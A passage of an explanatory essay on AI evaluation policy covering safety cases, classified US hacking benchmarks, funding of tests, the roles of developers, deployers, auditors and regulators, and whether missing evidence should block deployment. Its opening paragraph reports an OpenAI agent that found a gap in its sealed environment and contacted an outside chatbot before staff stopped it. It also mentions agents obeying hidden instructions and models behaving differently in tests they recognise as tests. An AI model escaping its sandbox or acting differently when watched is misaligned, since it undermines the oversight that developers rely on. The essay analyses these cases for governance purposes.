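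A restriction also has to work quickly when something goes wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sealed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. OpenAI now also uses an automatic shutdown when it detects internet access, which should help more.

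OpenAI decides whether its own evidence is good enough, which is a weakness of these reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A safety case can also be a well-organised argument built on bad tests. If one step relies on a model's good behaviour in a test it recognised as a test, the conclusion has the same problem. But an outsider who reads the argument can find the weak step, which is much harder with a list of benchmark scores. So the value of safety cases will depend a lot on whether the embedded assessors can read them in full and publish their disagreements.

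### The classified US benchmarks

The US government has tried to do some of this testing itself. A presidential order of June 2026 told several departments to create a classified process by 1 August for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

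On 3 August, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final. It didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still not public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government says it finished the framework on time, but outsiders can't tell whether the benchmarks work, how high the threshold is or which models have crossed it.

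Developers can't train on the questions in a secret hacking test, and testers can use real, unfixed flaws that would be dangerous to publish. Public tests were also failing by 2026. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

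But a secret result gives assurance only to the officials who can read it. A bank choosing a model learns nothing from it, and an outside researcher can't check whether the benchmarks are also saturated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept advanced AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The government could meet part of this demand without revealing any questions by publishing the date of each test, the version and scaffold tested, the kinds of skill covered and whether the best model still had room to improve.

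### Paying for better tests

Good tests are expensive, and whoever pays for one can rarely keep the benefit to themselves. If the bank funded a test of whether loan agents obey hidden instructions, rival banks could use it for free. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, even if they would all gain by sharing the bill.

AI companies have started to pay for some tests. The Next Web reports that Irregular, a testing firm that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, launched a benchmark of realistic attacks in June. Anthropic said it would build a benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to measure how much harm results when someone gets past a model's safeguards. These companies know where the old tests fail, but they benefit when their models score well. Public money seems most useful for properties that developers have little commercial reason to measure, such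 as whether a summariser leaves out more about some applicants than others.

Slater's four weeks are a strong argument against paying for a fixed list of questions, which models could outgrow in a month. They are a weaker argument against paying for a team that keeps a test up to date, for realistic simulated networks that testers can rearrange, or for experts who grade real work.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, whose authors write on the OECD's site but don't speak for the organisation, proposes five steps:

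1. Balance standard tests with ones adapted to different languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout a system's life, including after release.
3. Build an ecosystem with qualified examiners, clear ways of explaining results and protection for companies' secrets.
4. Fit the tests to an organisation's role, the technology and the setting.
5. Develop tests through an efficient process that people trust, with input from industry, governments, academics and civil society.

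The fourth step matters most for an agent, because the developer can test the model but only the bank can test its own combination of model, scaffold and loan files. The first step involves a trade-off. A test that every country runs the same way allows comparisons but may not suit any of them, and the more a country adapts the test, the less comparable its results become.

The roadmap is a sensible list of what a mature system needs, but it has no dates or budget and gives little help to someone who has to approve an agent next week. The authors count 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies, so some of the organisations that could do the work already exist.

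### Who should do what

Much of the interim work does not clearly belong to any one organisation. The vendor knows when the model changed, the bank knows what the agent does with it, and a regulator may know that three other banks had the same failure. The list below assigns each task to whoever has the information or the power to do it.

| Who | What to do before better tools exist |
|---|---|
| Developers | Warn customers before changing a model; publish the number of trials and the scaffold behind each safety result; list important properties they haven't tested |
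| Deployers | Keep a coverage table; test the exact system they run; reduce its permissions when a claim expires |
| Auditors | State the access they had and the version they examined; withdraw findings when a trigger occurs; refuse to certify what they couldn't test |
| Regulators | Define scope by what a system does to people; put an end date on every exclusion or delay; collect incident reports and share the lessons |
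| Public institutes | Build and maintain tests that no single buyer will fund; check other people's tests; publish what their secret tests cover |

Auditors are in the most awkward position because the company they examine usually pays them. An auditor who keeps leaving cells empty may lose the client to one who doesn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and want other ways of paying for audits. OpenAI has backed two California bills, AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors and SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments. Such standards could help honest auditors if the audited companies don't write them.

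AI institutes can't also do the regulators' job. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and offers to help develop better ones with industry. It isn't trying to make them compulsory. Unless someone else does, the most careful companies will adopt them and the rest can ignore them.

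### Should missing evidence block deployment?

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do with an empty cell. Some think a system shouldn't be used until someone has filled the cell. Others would allow its use but forbid claims that go beyond the evidence.

Those who want a block can point out that a limited claim protects only the people who read it. A loan applicant never sees the bank's table, so a note that nobody tested for hidden instructions won't help her if the agent emails her payslip to a stranger. A block also gives developers a reason to pay for the missing test, since they lose little by skipping it if they can sell the product anyway.

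However, some evidence about a system comes only from using it. OpenAI's long-task model passed the existing tests, and staff found its faults by working with it. A strict rule requiring valid tests before deployment would block nearly every system, since no general-purpose system has a valid test for every property that matters. Delay can also harm people if the system would have caught errors that tired loan officers miss. Regulators who act too early may write a bad test into law.

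*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this last problem an evidence dilemma, because waiting for better evidence can also leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper discusses California's SB 53, a 2025 law that lets the leading developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies powers to check it. The law is closer to limiting claims than to blocking products. Ziosi and colleagues consider it a first step, partly because it should produce the evidence that stricter rules would need.

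Institutions often have a better option than blocking a system or allowing it in full, which is to limit what it may do. Suppose a full test of the bank's email agent would take two months. Running the agent during that time would save $50,000, but a serious fault would cost $1 million. The bank should wait if the probability of such a fault is above 5%, but without the test it has no good way to know whether it is. Now suppose the agent may only write drafts for officers to send. The savings fall to $30,000 and the cost of a fault to $50,000. Drafts are then better than either full autonomy or waiting for any probability between about 2% and 60%, so the bank needs far less evidence to choose drafts than to choose between the other two.

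That result depends on whether officers read the drafts and on who pays the $1 million. If most of the harm falls on applicants and the bank's own share is only $100,000, full autonomy looks profitable to the bank at any probability below 50%, even though it could be terrible for everyone else. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require the restricted version when the harm falls on outsiders. When the harm falls mainly on the company that chose the system, and the company can undo it, limiting the claims is probably enough.

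The case for a full block is strongest when even one failure could be catastrophic and limited use can't safely reveal the danger. If a developer can no longer rule out that its model would help people build a biological weapon, it isn't reasonable to release the model to see what happens. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy its own models at a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but the company can change this policy. The June order can't provide a binding alternative, because a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* rules out using the order's testing provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

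Whoever blocks an AI system should also state what evidence they would accept for lifting the block. Otherwise a cautious official can always ask for one more test, and a developer in a hurry can dismiss any request as impossible to satisfy.
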